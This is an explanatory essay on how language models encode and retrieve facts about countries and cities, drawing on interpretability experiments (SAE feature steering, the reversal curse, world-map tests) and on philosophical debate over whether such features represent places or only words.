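An SAE can split one concept into several features or merge unrelated ones. Lindsey and colleagues found at least four features that respond most strongly to the exact word "capital". In the study of British and Italian place names, one SAE feature covered both north-eastern Italy and north-western England. Grouping related features reduces the splitting problem. When Deng and colleagues changed only the most influential feature for each country and relation instead of the whole group, success fell from 96% to 83% for countries, from 93% to 83% for relations, and from 90% to 75% for both together.

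Grouping features depends on the researchers' judgement. Deng and colleagues chose their country components partly by how removing them changed the model's answers, so the sensible results of removing them are not independent evidence. The steering results are more convincing because steering was tested on new prompts and had to produce a specific answer. Lindsey and colleagues avoided part of the problem by fixing their groups and labels before measuring the effects of an intervention.

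SAE features seem to be better units than neurons. In Chen, Cao and colleagues' *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), removing strongly active SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B reduced the probability of the correct answer by about 85%, while removing neurons that a standard method had linked to the fact reduced it by 45%. This comparison favours the features, because the residual stream contains what all the earlier layers have added, whereas a neuron makes only one contribution. Features of the MLP activations allow a fairer comparison, and removing them reduced the probability by 73%. Some of that drop may come from general damage to the model, since the method selected features for their activity rather than their specificity to the fact.

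An SAE also leaves part of each activation unexplained. When Deng and colleagues changed a feature, they replaced the activation in every layer with the SAE's reconstruction, which discards the unexplained part. The model still answered unrelated country questions correctly, so the reconstructions must have kept the information those questions need. Transcoders did worse. For some translation prompts, the researchers could remove nearly all of the strongest features without changing the answer, and changing the target language succeeded only 27% of the time. They attribute this at least partly to information in the unexplained part, which can influence an answer without appearing in any feature.

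Even when features cover a concept, removing them may not remove everything related to it. When Deng and colleagues replaced the features for "fish" with those for "here" in translation questions, the model gave the Spanish and German words for "sea", apparently because other features kept the topic of water active.

Changing one attribute of an entity without changing the others is a harder test. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether a method can do this. For example, after an intervention that moves Paris to Japan, the model should answer "Japan" when asked for the country but still say that people in Paris speak French. SAEs did worse on this benchmark than methods that learn directions from labelled examples. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tried to change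 a city's country without changing its continent, and the reverse. The four sets of SAEs they tested struggled to match even individual neurons.

The features may separate the attributes poorly in part because the model itself does not keep them apart. If it derives the continent from the country, no feature could change one without the other. But methods that used labels separated the attributes better, so this cannot be the whole reason.

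These failures are consistent with the success with China and Nigeria, where the aim was to change everything about the country at once. The same Nigeria component produced Nigeria's capital, currency and language, so it is a group of features for the country as a whole. The experiments do not show that the model has separate features for "capital is Abuja" and "currency is the naira".

### Does strong steering push the model outside its normal range?

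Anthropic's researchers raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature far above its normal maximum, which gave the later layers of Claude 3 Sonnet an input unlike anything in training. Ferrando and colleagues also made a large change, adding a vector about twice as long as the residual stream's own.

Deng and colleagues needed much smaller changes, but only a narrow range worked. The table shows the success rates when they added different shares of a feature's highest recorded activation.

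| Share added | Country changed | Relation changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87% | 17% |
| 0.10 | 96% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 54% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 70% |
| 0.40 | 15% | 93% |
| 1.00 | 18% | 63% |

Country steering had mostly failed once the strength reached a quarter of the maximum, although an ordinary sentence about Nigeria can activate the same features at full strength. This is probably because a component contains many features in many layers, and their effects add up. Adding 10% per feature may therefore change the model's processing much more than it sounds.

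The suppression in the Dallas experiment is also abnormal because Lindsey and colleagues set the Texas features to −2 times their original value. A feature's activation is normally zero or positive, so a negative value changes the residual stream in a way that never occurs in ordinary text.

The model's answers switched to the capital of the exact place whose features the researchers inserted, though. If the interventions merely disrupted the model, its answers should have become incoherent instead, as they often did when Deng and colleagues steered verbs. The transplants of relation signals in Mistral 7B also avoid the problem of scale, since they used unaltered activations from real prompts. They moved whole activations, so they cannot identify the features responsible, but they support the same separation between the country and the question about it.

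## Does the model use what it encodes consistently?

When researchers swapped the features for China with those for Nigeria, Gemma 2 2B usually changed its answers about the capital, the currency and the language to match. Without this kind of intervention, models are often less consistent than they should be if they held countries and facts as one connected body of information. A model may learn a fact in only one direction, or make accurate predictions from an inconsistent map. The problem can be in storage (the weights lack the link), retrieval (the weights contain the link, but the prompt doesn't bring it out) or use (the information is present, but the answer doesn't follow from it).

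### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities that no model could have read about and fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on sentences about them. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. The training data also included other facts in both orders, to show the model that such sentences can be reversed.

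For facts learned with the description first, the largest GPT-3 model answered 96.7% of new questions with the right name. For facts learned with the name first, it never gave the right name when asked about the description, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. A larger dataset didn't help a small GPT-3 model, and Llama 1 failed in the same way. But when the sentence was in the prompt rather than learned in training, GPT-3 models of all sizes reversed it in 97 to 100% of cases.

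An associative memory has the same weakness. If France is (1, 0) and Paris is (0, 1), the matrix W = Paris·Franceᵀ maps France to Paris, but multiplying W by Paris gives (0, 0). The transposed matrix would map Paris back to France, but the model only multiplies by W. Ravfogel and colleagues' alternative also stores the fact in only one direction, because it puts a code for Canberra into Australia's vector and nothing about Australia into Canberra's. Only a memory that scores pairs purely by similarity would work equally well in both directions, so the reversal curse is evidence against that kind of memory for these facts.

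Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When they asked it to name a child of each of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but did not name Cruise as her son. The second test included only parents GPT-4 had already named correctly, so the gap is wider than the two percentages suggest. The researchers call this result tentative because they did not know what GPT-4's training text contained.

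A large training set hides the problem for well-known facts because it gives them in both orders, with some sentences mentioning France before Paris and others mentioning Paris first. But a few names account for most mentions, and Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the reversal curse therefore persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test must also use statements that imply their reversal, unlike "Canberra is a city", which does not imply that a city is Canberra.

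### One fact or two?

Training that makes a model predict earlier words from later ones removes much of the asymmetry. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, compared with 0% for Llama. Models trained this way might store one fact that they can use in both directions, or they might store a separate fact for each direction.

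*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports evidence that models store the two directions of a fact separately. On facts about invented celebrities, BERT, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, scored 86.4% in the direction left out of training. Gemma 3 4B scored 45.0% after fine-tuning to restore hidden words, but close to zero after ordinary next-word training, so the reversal curse also affects a model from 2025. Reversal accuracy fell to 0% when the training never hid the first name in a fact, because the models needed practice in producing that name.

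Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the MLP activations for 20 facts with those for their reverses. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier could not distinguish this difference from the difference between the fact and certain other facts. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy results because the researchers measured each activation just before the model named the answer. A fact and its reverse have different answers, so their activations would differ even if both answers came from one record.

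In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) got models to answer some reversed questions without training them on reversed facts. They added training statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who is married to whom. A model with one billion parameters then answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none.

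A small matrix shows how this could work. The columns are the person in the question and the rows are the answer:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | x |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |

The 1 at the bottom left records that Alice's husband is Bob, and the two 1s on the diagonal come from the identity statements. No training sentence determines x, the link from Bob back to Alice. But in the one-layer transformer that Ma and colleagues analyse, training favours the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main directions. For this matrix, the norm is

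√(3 + x² + 2·|1 − x|).

The norm is about 2.24 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so training fills in the missing reverse link. Without the identity statements, the diagonal entries stay at zero and the norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is 0, so the reverse link never forms.

The proof assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband", so the model is already given that one relation undoes the other. Even so, the result suggests that a transformer could store a two-way link, and that the curse arises because training tends to produce a different solution.

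### Reverse questions in newer models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question follows the order of the Wikipedia text, such as "Where did the band Oasis play its first gig?" The reverse question is "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" Among facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original passage, it recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. When it was allowed to generate intermediate text before answering, the gap shrank from nine percentage points to two.

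In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have the association in both directions and fail only to retrieve it. But the result is also compatible with a one-way link, because a multiple-choice question includes the name among its options. When "Oasis" is listed, the model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk club, which is the direction it learned.

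People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet from Z to A. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark as the one they found in models, where learning a fact in one order gave no advantage in recalling it in the other. This failure is evidence against stored structure when the facts are newly trained, but for well-known facts in recent models it is mostly a moderate difficulty with retrieval.

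### What follows from an edited fact?

If a model's knowledge is connected, an edit that makes it place the Space Needle in Paris should also make it place the Space Needle in France and include it among the landmarks of Paris. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects. One of them is known to fail. Berglund and colleagues note that the edits Meng and colleagues made with ROME do not work in both directions, which suggests that models may store an association differently for each direction.

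ROME's formula explains why. The edit changes what one matrix returns for the key that "Space Needle" produces. A prompt about landmarks in Paris produces a different key, so the matrix returns almost the same value as before. It is harder to predict whether the model now places the Space Needle in France. Later layers might derive France from the new value, but other layers may still add the United States to the activation.

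A model can infer the consequences of a new fact when its training data contain a suitable pattern. Ma and colleagues describe a task in which a model learns where many people live and which languages they speak. It then learns only that Mike lives in Japan and has to infer that he speaks Japanese, which it can do by applying the link between country and language that it learned from other people. The researchers prove that, in their one-layer model, reversal with identity statements is mathematically equivalent to a task of this kind.

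A model's failure to update related facts after an edit is weaker evidence against connected storage than the reversal experiments are. An edit directly changes one matrix, whereas ordinary text about a real change would mention many of its consequences. People also sometimes fail to apply a new fact everywhere it matters. Someone who knows that a friend has moved to Tokyo may still phone at three in the morning Tokyo time. They can usually work out the time difference when asked, so they failed to use what they knew.

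### Good directions from an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested coherence on a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned taxi rides into sequences that give a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers only on these sequences, with no ordinary text, to predict the next direction.

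By the usual measures, the models had learned the city. Their routes between new pairs of points were valid 96% to 99% of the time. A linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations in more than 90% of cases, locating it much more precisely than any probe for latitude and longitude in Llama 2.

Predicting a legal next step can be easy, however. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a Connect-4 board with 1,000 rows, on which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

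They therefore used two stricter tests. In the first, two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the second, the routes lead to different situations, and the model should detect which continuations are legal in only one of them. The model counts as allowing a direction if it gives that direction a probability above 1%.

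| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection found by probe | Same situation treated alike | Differences detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The scores of the two models trained on shortest routes are probably too low. A shortest route rarely includes a turn away from the destination, so a model trained on such routes should give that turn almost no probability, even when it is legal. This doesn't explain why the model trained on random routes made different predictions in half of the identical situations. In those cases, its predictions must have depended on the route the taxi had taken, although a probe could nearly always identify the taxi's location.

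The researchers then reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 of this model's routes. It contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, they added errors to routes from the true map at the same rate as the model's. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the true one, so occasional errors alone cannot explain the impossible streets.

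An incoherent map matters most when something unexpected happens. When the researchers forced a detour at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to about two thirds. The model trained on random routes still produced valid routes 97% of the time when random legal turns replaced half of its choices. Its map also had impossible streets, but they did little harm on this task.

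Vafa and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they gave language models puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it accepted the same further statements after both sets only 21% of the time.

Some of the incoherence on the Manhattan map may come from the networks' size and shape. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the experiment with 48 layers instead of 12 and about as many parameters as the smaller original model. The extra depth improved performance substantially, while wider activations made almost no difference. The new experiment also avoided test routes that required more planning than the training routes, since errors caused by poor planning can look like errors in the map. *Toward Consistent World Models with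 Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still uses the original benchmark because that benchmark reveals broken connections that next-step accuracy does not.

The experiment is evidence against a coherent stored map and against consistent use of the location that the activations contain. People's mental maps have errors too. Many people assume that Reno is east of Los Angeles because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is farther west. They infer the city's position from its state's, much as a model would if it had region labels instead of coordinates.

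### Answers that models encode but don't give

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. The model must be right more than half the time on at least one of two such prompts. They count a fact as known only if, without the passage, the model is right more than half the time on each of four questions, two direct and two reverse.

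By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and recalled 63.3% of those it encoded. For the most visited pages, it encoded 99.5% of facts and recalled 84.6% of those. Smaller models encoded fewer facts. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts with one billion parameters and 23% with 27 billion.

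The definitions exaggerate the gap between encoding and recall, because encoding requires passing only one question while recall requires passing all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would pass all four for only 66% of facts. The passage may also help the model infer an answer, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that it could guess. But the difference between popular and rare facts can't come from the definitions alone, since the same definitions apply to both.

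Models can encode a fact yet fail to produce it in a large number of attempts, according to *Inside-Out*, a 2025 study cited in *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026). *Thinking to Recall* tested whether thinking before answering helps models produce such facts. It used models that can answer with or without thinking, so the weights were the same in both cases. Most of the questions needed only one fact, so there was little to work out step by step. Thinking still increased the share of questions that the models answered correctly at least once, even when they had 100 attempts.

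Part of the benefit came from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. With more than about 2,000 tokens of this filler, results on the first set got worse again, and over many attempts filler never helped as much as real reasoning.

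The rest of the benefit of thinking came from recalling related facts. Without thinking, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the others in the prompt with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the benefit, while meaningless text of similar length helped much less. So facts about the same topic are connected at least in the sense that stating some makes others easier to retrieve.

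These connections can also lead the model to wrong answers. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

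Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that their theory of written-out steps may explain why thinking helps recall. The theory fits only in part, because it concerns questions that chain several facts together. Calderon and colleagues compare the effect to retrieving a word on the tip of one's tongue by thinking about related things. In their tests, thinking let the thinking-optimised models recall 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they had not encoded. Most failures to recall encoded facts directly are therefore failures of retrieval and don't count against stored structure.

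### Recall can produce a false answer

A model can retrieve a real association and still give a false answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The two names often occur together, so the model retrieves that association and wrongly uses it to answer a question about his birthplace. Many people make the same kind of mistake when they name Sydney as Australia's capital.

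The researchers asked Llama 3 8B 12,293 questions and sorted its wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject. Like Geva and colleagues, they blocked attention from the subject to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted a wrong answer as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. 1,406 wrong answers met this threshold. Another 7,381 depended less on the subject; for example, the model might guess the birthplace of someone it has little information about.

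Methods for detecting errors from a model's internal signals mostly failed on associated errors. The chance that a detector rated a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one was 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors and 0.86 to 0.93 for less associated ones, where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers also trained the model to decline questions it would get wrong. It learned to decline 82% of the questions that led to less associated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated errors.

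Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the sorting method selects them for their reliance on the subject. But disturbing the activations for the subject, or those at the end of the prompt, also affected the two groups in similar ways, and the sorting used neither measurement. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. The features for known and unknown entities that Ferrando and colleagues found fit this account. They could flag a question about the birthplace of someone the model doesn't know, but they would not distinguish a correct answer about Obama's birthplace (Honolulu) from a wrong one (Chicago), because Obama is a known entity in both cases.

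## Are these features about countries or only about words?

Calling "Chicago" a false answer to a question about Barack Obama's birthplace assumes that the model's activations are about a man and a city. If they are only about words, "Chicago" is a worse continuation than "Honolulu", but nothing inside the model is true or false about Hawaii. The same doubt applies to every feature that researchers name after a country. A "France" feature responds to text about France, and changing it changes what the model writes about France. But text about France also contains many words such as "French" and "Paris", so the feature could represent the country or only track how people use those words.

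Philosophers who study representation mostly agree that an activation can correlate with a property without representing it. Harding proposed in 2023 that an activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses this information to perform a task, and the activation could in principle misrepresent the property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps versions of the first two requirements but rejects the third.

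### Information about France

Yetman measures information by how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, R) = H(X) − H(X|R).

H(X) is the entropy of X, or how surprising its value is on average, and H(X|R) is the entropy that remains once R is known. Suppose X is the topic of a passage, and half the passages are about France and half about Japan. Then H(X) is 1 bit. Let R be whether a "France" feature is active. If it is active on 90% of the passages about France and 10% of those about Japan, H(X|R) is 0.47 bits, so the feature carries 0.53 bits of information about the topic.

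If every passage names its country, the result would be the same if X were the country name instead of the passage's topic, so information can't separate the country from the word. Williams (2025) adds in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that words are often a poor sign of things. Smoke usually means there is a fire nearby, but people write about places far away, long gone or fictional.

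A probe can also find information that the network does not represent. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) imagine an Othello network whose activations record only the moves so far. A powerful enough probe could still compute the board from those moves.

### Using the information

According to Yetman, a state represents something if four conditions are met: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. Yetman does not claim that all four conditions are necessary.

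Yetman illustrates this with a map of Toronto. Someone who uses the map only to mop up spilled milk isn't using its information about the streets. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but its owner does nothing related to ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink.

Some country features come close to meeting all four conditions. When researchers replaced China's features with Nigeria's in Gemma 2 2B, the model's answers about capital, currency and language usually changed to match. But Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text, and the conditions do not settle it. A "France" feature meets them if it represents France, because the model's answers about France depend on it. It also meets them if it represents the way people use the word "France", because a text-only model deals with France only by predicting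 words, whereas the owner of the map walks through Toronto itself.

### The possibility of error

The two interpretations differ in what counts as a mistake. Suppose a "France" feature is active on a sentence about Paris, Texas. This is an error if the feature is supposed to indicate that the text concerns France, but not if it only tracks the words that usually accompany "Paris".

In a similar example from Williams, Poland moves its capital to Kraków and the news spreads slowly. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland but right about what most people would write. To decide whether the model has made an error, we need to know what it is supposed to do, and that can't depend on which description a researcher prefers. Beckmann and Queloz describe two proposals. The first requires only that other people can judge the model's answers correct or incorrect, which is easy to satisfy.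 The second requires the internal state to have the function of representing France, so that its activity in response to something else counts as a malfunction.

Yetman rejects the requirement because an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success. A traveller who reads an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about all the side streets. These cases show that representations don't explain success or failure on their own, but not that a representation can lack standards of accuracy. Calling the second map wrong about the side streets already assumes that it represents them.

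### An octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning", however much text it is given. They imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. Its replies may seem sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut, so it cannot connect the signal "coconut" with the fruit.

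*Climbing towards NLU* defines a language model as any system trained only to predict strings, and meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what someone intends to communicate with it. The argument uses both definitions as premises. It also assumes that training text contains only forms, and that nobody can learn a relation from only one of its two sides.

Critics can dispute every premise except the one about training text. The definition of a language model excludes current chatbots, which companies also train on human judgements and often on images, so the conclusion does not apply to them. The definition of meaning is demanding, because an activation might represent France even if the model never intends to communicate anything. Williams notes that Bender and Koller asked whether models understand expressions, not whether their internal states represent things, although the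 octopus raises a similar problem for both questions.

The assumption about learning from one side is the most important, and it is doubtful because the two sides are not independent. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the form of language often follows the structure of the world. For example, people tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". The map that researchers recover from word counts is a larger example. A defender of Bender and Koller could accept this and say that the octopus might work out the layout of an archipelago from the telegraph messages without ever learning that it was a layout of islands.

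Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. They therefore consider a stronger version of the story, in which the islanders never notice the switch. In that version, the octopus already performs perfectly, so better performance can't refute the argument.

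People can also talk about things they have never encountered. Most have never been near enriched uranium, but their statements are still about uranium because they learned the word from others who had contact with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in such a chain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related argument by Mandelkern and Linzen, who suggest that models may inherit reference from the community whose text they learn from, as people do when they refer to the mathematician Peano. A sceptic can reply that people who pick up the name intend to refer to whoever others call Peano, and that a model may have no such intention. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

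### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the octopus argument's assumption that reference determines meaning. They hold that a concept gets its meaning largely from its role, or how it relates to other concepts. This view is one of the two theories Hinton started from in 1986. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives as examples justice, prime numbers and quarks, which people understand mainly through their connections with other ideas because nobody perceives them directly.

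If text is enough to learn these relations, a text-only model can have meanings too. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers can't determine whether a model has meanings by looking at its training data or objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. A "France" feature would mean France to the extent that its links to "Paris", "Europe" and "the euro" work as they do in human thought.

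Coelho Mollo and Millière object that such links never lead out of the network. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words. They make an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences it permits. "France" is different because it refers to a particular place. But Piantadosi and Hill claim only that models probably capture important aspects of meaning, so their view is compatible with the objection if reference is a separate aspect.

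Their account also has to specify which links contribute to a concept's meaning. Some models learn a fact about a person in one direction and can't use it in the other. If every link contributes, a model that can get from France to Paris but not from Paris to France has a different concept of Paris from ours. It seems more natural to say that the model has our concept but lacks a fact, which would mean that only some links contribute.

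### Functions created by training

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a connection to the world outside the network. They require an activation to carry information about France and to have the function of doing so. In the theory they adopt from biology, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it persists. Hearts both pump blood and make noise, but pumping is their function because it helped past animals survive. A heart is therefore malfunctioning if it stops pumping, but not if it pumps silently.

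On one account, training gives a model's activations a function, as natural selection does for biological traits. Suppose a company shows human judges two answers from a chat model, one naming Paris as the capital of France and one naming Lyon. The judges prefer "Paris" because it is true, and the company adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. This favours activations that carry information about the capital, because they help the model give true answers. Those activations acquire the function of tracking the capital, so they misrepresent it if they indicate Lyon. This meets the requirement that a representation can be wrong, without depending on how anyone later interprets the model.

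A critic could say that the real function is to win approval, because training depends only on the judges' choices. If most judges believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". Williams's discussion of frogs suggests a reply. Frogs snap at small black flying things, but the habit persisted because those things were usually flies, so its function is to catch flies. Judges likewise approve of "Paris" mostly because Paris is the capital of France. The reply is weaker for facts that judges do not check or often get wrong.

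Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that this stage of training matters so much, arguing that it mainly controls the output and does not significantly alter the model's internal representations. If so, a "France" feature would have formed before any judge saw an answer. The philosopher Grindrod raises a similar objection, and Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that training can give a model's states a function even if it contributes only a little to the model's abilities. This is true, but a training step that leaves a feature and its connections unchanged can at most add a new reason why they persist.

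Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that predicting text can create such functions without judges. A single fact about France can appear in thousands of sentences. A model that stores the fact once and derives the sentences from it needs fewer parameters than one that stores every sentence, so training should favour storing the fact. Their main example is the Othello network, which learned only from lists of moves. When researchers changed a piece in its activations from "yours" to "mine", its predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that most text lacks the strict rules of a game, and they make this claim only for limited domains.

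Beckmann and Queloz describe a sceptic who would respond that any network that compresses text efficiently must contain variables that correlate with whatever produced the text, so finding such a variable does not show that it is about that source. The disagreement is over whether being useful for prediction gives an internal state the function of tracking France or only of tracking text about France.

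Training on images would not by itself settle whether these features are about countries or only about words. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Linking the word "France" to pictures of the Eiffel Tower connects one internal state to another, and the model succeeds whenever it finds the right caption, regardless of the facts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account implies that two identical networks can differ in what they represent. Suppose someone sets a network's weights at random and, by chance, they exactly match those of a trained model. Both networks answer "Paris", and every intervention affects them in the same way. But the random copy has no training history, so Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that its activations represent nothing. Yetman's conditions do not mention history, so the copy could probably meet them. This gives Yetman's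 conditions an advantage for anyone who wants representations to explain what a model does now rather than how it came to do it.

### Why a matching shape is not enough

Another way to connect a "France" feature to France is through the arrangement of all the country features. If the activations for places form a map, perhaps each activation represents the place at the corresponding point on the real map. Williams examines this idea in detail. Two structures correspond if we can pair their elements so that relations in one match relations in the other. The matching relations can be of different kinds. In a rat's brain, for example, strong connections between certain cells correspond to short distances between places.

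Such matches are easy to find. Suppose one direction in a model's activations has the value 1 for Portugal, 2 for Spain and 3 for France:

| Country | Value | Longitude of capital | Latitude of capital | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1 | 9° W | 39° N | 11 million |
| Spain | 2 | 4° W | 40° N | 49 million |
| France | 3 | 2° E | 49° N | 69 million |

The values put the countries in the right order from west to east, from south to north and by population. Adding Germany with the value 4 would not help distinguish these orders, because Berlin is farther east and north than Paris and Germany has more people than France. Adding Iceland would, because its capital is the farthest north but also the farthest west. Adding more countries narrows down the possibilities, but it can't rule out that the values match word statistics if those statistics also follow the map.

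Researchers also supply the pairing. They match the activation for the word "France" with the country France because they know what the word means. If they could choose any pairing, they could match the three values to any three things that have an order. Even with the pairing fixed, similarities between vectors don't determine everything. In the earlier example of three towns along a road, reversing the sign of the first coordinate leaves every dot product unchanged, so the dot products don't show which end of the road is which.

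Yetman describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, taken from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they reassigned all the names in a way that preserved the relations between colours, the model scored 36%. With a random reassignment, it scored 13%. Yetman uses the result to argue that the model was not just looking up memorised pairs. The result also suggests that the model's representation of how colours relate did not by itself tie names to particular colours, since a few dozen examples were enough to pair them differently.

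Williams therefore requires the model to exploit the match, which involves two conditions. First, the model's processing must be sensitive to the relations between its internal states. If the shades of someone's neurons happened to match the distances between cities, the shades would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. Second, the match must help explain why the model succeeds at its tasks. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

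There is some evidence that models are sensitive to relations between vectors. In an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick that Williams discusses, a model answered a question about Poland's capital by adding a particular vector in certain layers. Adding the same vector when the model was about to output "China" made it more likely to output "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it made the right capital more likely without making it the model's answer. Even if the intervention always worked, it would show only that the model uses a relation between vectors. That relation could correspond to the one between countries and their capitals or to one between two classes of words.

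Williams proposes changing the two matches separately to find out which explains the model's success. Sydney is mentioned with Australia more often than Canberra is, and Lagos with Nigeria more often than Abuja, so the facts and the word statistics differ. Researchers could adjust a layer's geometry to fit the true capitals better, then to fit the word statistics better, and see which change improves the answers more. Better answers are more probable ones if the model was trained only to predict text, and truer ones if it was trained on human judgements of accuracy.

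Chen and colleagues' experiment on city coordinates did only part of this. Pushing activations away from the true coordinates ruined the answers, but the researchers did not compare the effect with that of pushing activations away from the word statistics. They also scored the answers for truth, although neither model had been trained on human feedback.

The test may be hard to carry out because "word statistics" can mean several things. "Sydney" appears near "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, but "Canberra" follows "The capital of Australia is" more often. Statistics that take more context into account agree more closely with the facts. The two still differ clearly mainly where many people are mistaken or the world has recently changed, as in the Kraków example.

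Another test is to have a model continue a text by someone with poor geography. Williams suggests that the model might start from the true capital and then adjust its answer. If so, its middle layers should contain information about Canberra even when it writes "Sydney" as Australia's capital. This would be hard to explain by the statistics of that person's words alone, though a sceptic could still attribute it to the statistics of better-informed text.

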